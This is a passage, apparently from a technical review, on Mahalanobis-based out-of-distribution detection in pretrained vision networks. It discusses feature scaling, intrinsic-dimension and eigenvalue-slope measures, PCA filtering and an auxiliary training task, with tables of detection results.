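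Scaling a vector of 1,024 features to length 1 removes only one dimension, so lower dimension does not explain the gain. Scaling also removes the two exceptions to the trend with size in the table of families above. FPR95 now falls with size, from 28.6% to 21.0% to 18.8% for the three ConvNeXtV2 networks and from 26.7% to 24.7% for the two SwinV2 networks. The wider networks in these families had looked no better only because the plain score handled their feature lengths badly.

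### Predicting detection from ID geometry

If geometry matters more than width, a measure computed from ID data alone might predict how well a detector will work. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz, 2026) looks for such a measure across many pretrained vision networks, with ImageNet as training data.

The product $m\,|s|$ combines two quantities. The local intrinsic dimension, $m$, is estimated from the 50 nearest neighbours of each input and averaged. The spread of variance within classes is described by $|s|$, the absolute slope of the best-fitting line through the logarithms of the within-class covariance eigenvalues, ranked from largest to smallest. A steep slope means that a few directions hold most of the variance. Across networks and versions of the Mahalanobis score, a lower $m\,|s|$ went with better detection.

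They argue that there is a trade-off: detection needs compact classes when the data vary locally in few directions, but the classes can be looser when the data vary in many, because outliers then have more ways to deviate. This could explain why good networks keep the product steady, but not why a lower product is better.

Width may also contribute to the correlation. If the largest eigenvalue is 1,000 times the smallest and the logarithms of the eigenvalues fall along a straight line, the slope is 0.0090 with 768 features and 0.0067 with 1,024. A wider network therefore gets a lower $|s|$ from the same range of variances. Since larger networks often detect outliers better, some of the correlation could reflect size. Comparing networks with equal numbers of features would separate the effect of width from that of $|s|$.

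Janiak and colleagues also tested how well networks detected outliers using only some of the directions, starting from either the highest or the lowest variance. Some networks came close to their best result with only a few high-variance directions, while others needed most of them. One vision transformer did best with mainly low-variance directions. No fixed number or choice of directions would suit all of these networks.

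They then generalised the scaling step with an adjustable exponent:

$$\phi_\beta(z) = \frac{z}{\lVert z\rVert^{\beta}}$$

Setting $\beta = 0$ leaves the features unchanged, and $\beta = 1$ gives every vector length 1. Values in between reduce the differences in length without removing them. For example, $\beta = 0.5$ shortens vectors of length 10 and 40 to about 3.2 and 6.3, so the second is twice as long as the first instead of four times as long.

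The best exponent β varied between networks and outlier sets. To choose β without outliers, the researchers compute $m\,|s|$ for values from −2 to 2 and look for the most pronounced turning point. This is a maximum for some networks and a minimum for others, although the comparison between networks might suggest always minimising the product. The table gives FPR95 for the Mahalanobis score, averaged over five outlier sets.

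| Network | Unscaled | Length 1 | Chosen exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L, pretrained on more classes | 25.3% | 28.2% | 25.3% |
| CLIP, pretrained on more classes | 33.5% | 27.8% | 26.4% |
| EVA02, pretrained on more classes | 40.8% | 38.2% | 39.5% |
| Average of 12 networks | 37.2% | 36.0% | 35.3% |

On average, the rule did only slightly better than length 1, but it avoided the harm that full scaling does to well-behaved vision transformers. For EVA02, it gave an exponent that performed worse than 1.

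### Filtering out low-variance directions

Another approach keeps only the directions in which the training features vary most. In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) ran PCA on the training features, kept enough components to preserve a fixed share of the variance, and computed detection scores from the filtered features. They used small image datasets such as CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet.

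For VGG-13, a convolutional network, filtering improved the Mahalanobis score in 50 of 64 paired comparisons. This is consistent with the Gaussian model, in which keeping 10 of 512 directions, for example, improves a whitened distance if those directions contain more than about 14% of the squared shift. The network had also collapsed strongly, which concentrates the training variance in a few directions between the classes. Even so, the filtered Mahalanobis score was not among the best detectors for VGG-13.

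On vision transformers, the largest gains from filtering went to different scores. These gains came from using separate components for each class and filtering each input with those of its predicted class. On VGG-13, this class-specific filtering made some scores worse. Any such filter also discards outliers' deviations in low-variance directions, which were enough to detect house numbers in Kamoi and Kobayashi's experiment.

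Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also tried to predict a shortlist of detectors that would suit a network, using eight measures of neural collapse. They fitted the prediction on VGG-13 networks and applied it to ResNet-18 networks. Using the best detector on the shortlist reduced the performance gap to the best available detector by 55% to 80%, compared with always using the strongest single detector. On 47 ImageNet networks, however, a random shortlist of the same size did about as well.

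### When features have too few dimensions

*Beyond the Class Subspace* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2026) found that networks trained on a single kind of image, such as tissue slides or satellite photographs, were poor at out-of-distribution detection even though their features varied in very few directions. This suggests that extra dimensions are not the main problem.

They trained a ResNet-50, which produces 2,048 features, on each of eight such datasets. To count the directions in use, they exponentiated the entropy of the eigenvalues' shares of the variance, which again gives $k$ for $k$ directions with equal variance. In six of the eight datasets, this effective rank was within about 15% of the number of training classes. For a dataset of colon tissue slides with six training classes, it was 5.2.

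A linear example shows why this harms detection. Suppose that two classes differ only along a direction $a$, and that training penalises large weights. The penalty removes every part of the network's weight matrix $A$ that does not respond to $a$, since those parts do nothing for classification. An outlier that differs from an ID input by a vector $\delta$ perpendicular to $a$ then produces

$$A(x+\delta) - Ax = A\delta = 0$$

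so its features are identical to those of the ID input. Whitening cannot help, because there is no difference left to amplify. In a network trained only on tissue slides, the features that distinguish slides from other pictures are of this kind, since all the classes share them.

Real networks retain some of these differences. In nearly all of the researchers' tests, outliers still deviated more outside the main directions than ID inputs did. The Mahalanobis score, which amplifies small deviations in those other directions, had an AUROC of 91.2% on images from other domains, compared with 87.4% for the nearest-neighbour score.

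To preserve more directions, Yang and colleagues added a second task to the training. They took features from a frozen DINOv2 network, removed the directions that separate the training classes, and trained the ResNet-50 to predict both the class and the remaining features. After training, they discarded DINOv2 and the part that predicted its features. The table gives AUROC for the Mahalanobis score, averaged over the eight datasets.

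| Features | Images from other domains | Unseen classes from the same domain |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 91.2% | 72.4% |
| ResNet-50, with the added task | 95.6% | 77.6% |
| Frozen DINOv2 | 99.6% | 62.3% |

The added task raised the effective rank in 39 of 40 training runs, for example from 5.2 to 12.1 on colon tissue. Average classification accuracy did not fall. As with SNN, the experiment cannot show that the change in dimension alone caused the improvement, because the task also taught the network what DINOv2 responds to.

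Frozen DINOv2 was best at detecting images from other domains but worst at detecting unseen classes from the same domain. Its general-purpose features easily distinguish a tissue slide from a street scene but, according to the study, carry little of the information that separates one tissue class from another.

This also helps reconcile the two findings about neural collapse. The ten classes of CIFAR-10 are varied, so features that separate them probably respond to many other objects too. Contracting the classes then makes outliers stand out. When all the classes come from a single domain, the features that would reveal an outlier don't help with classification, and training shrinks the outlier's deviation along with the variation within classes.
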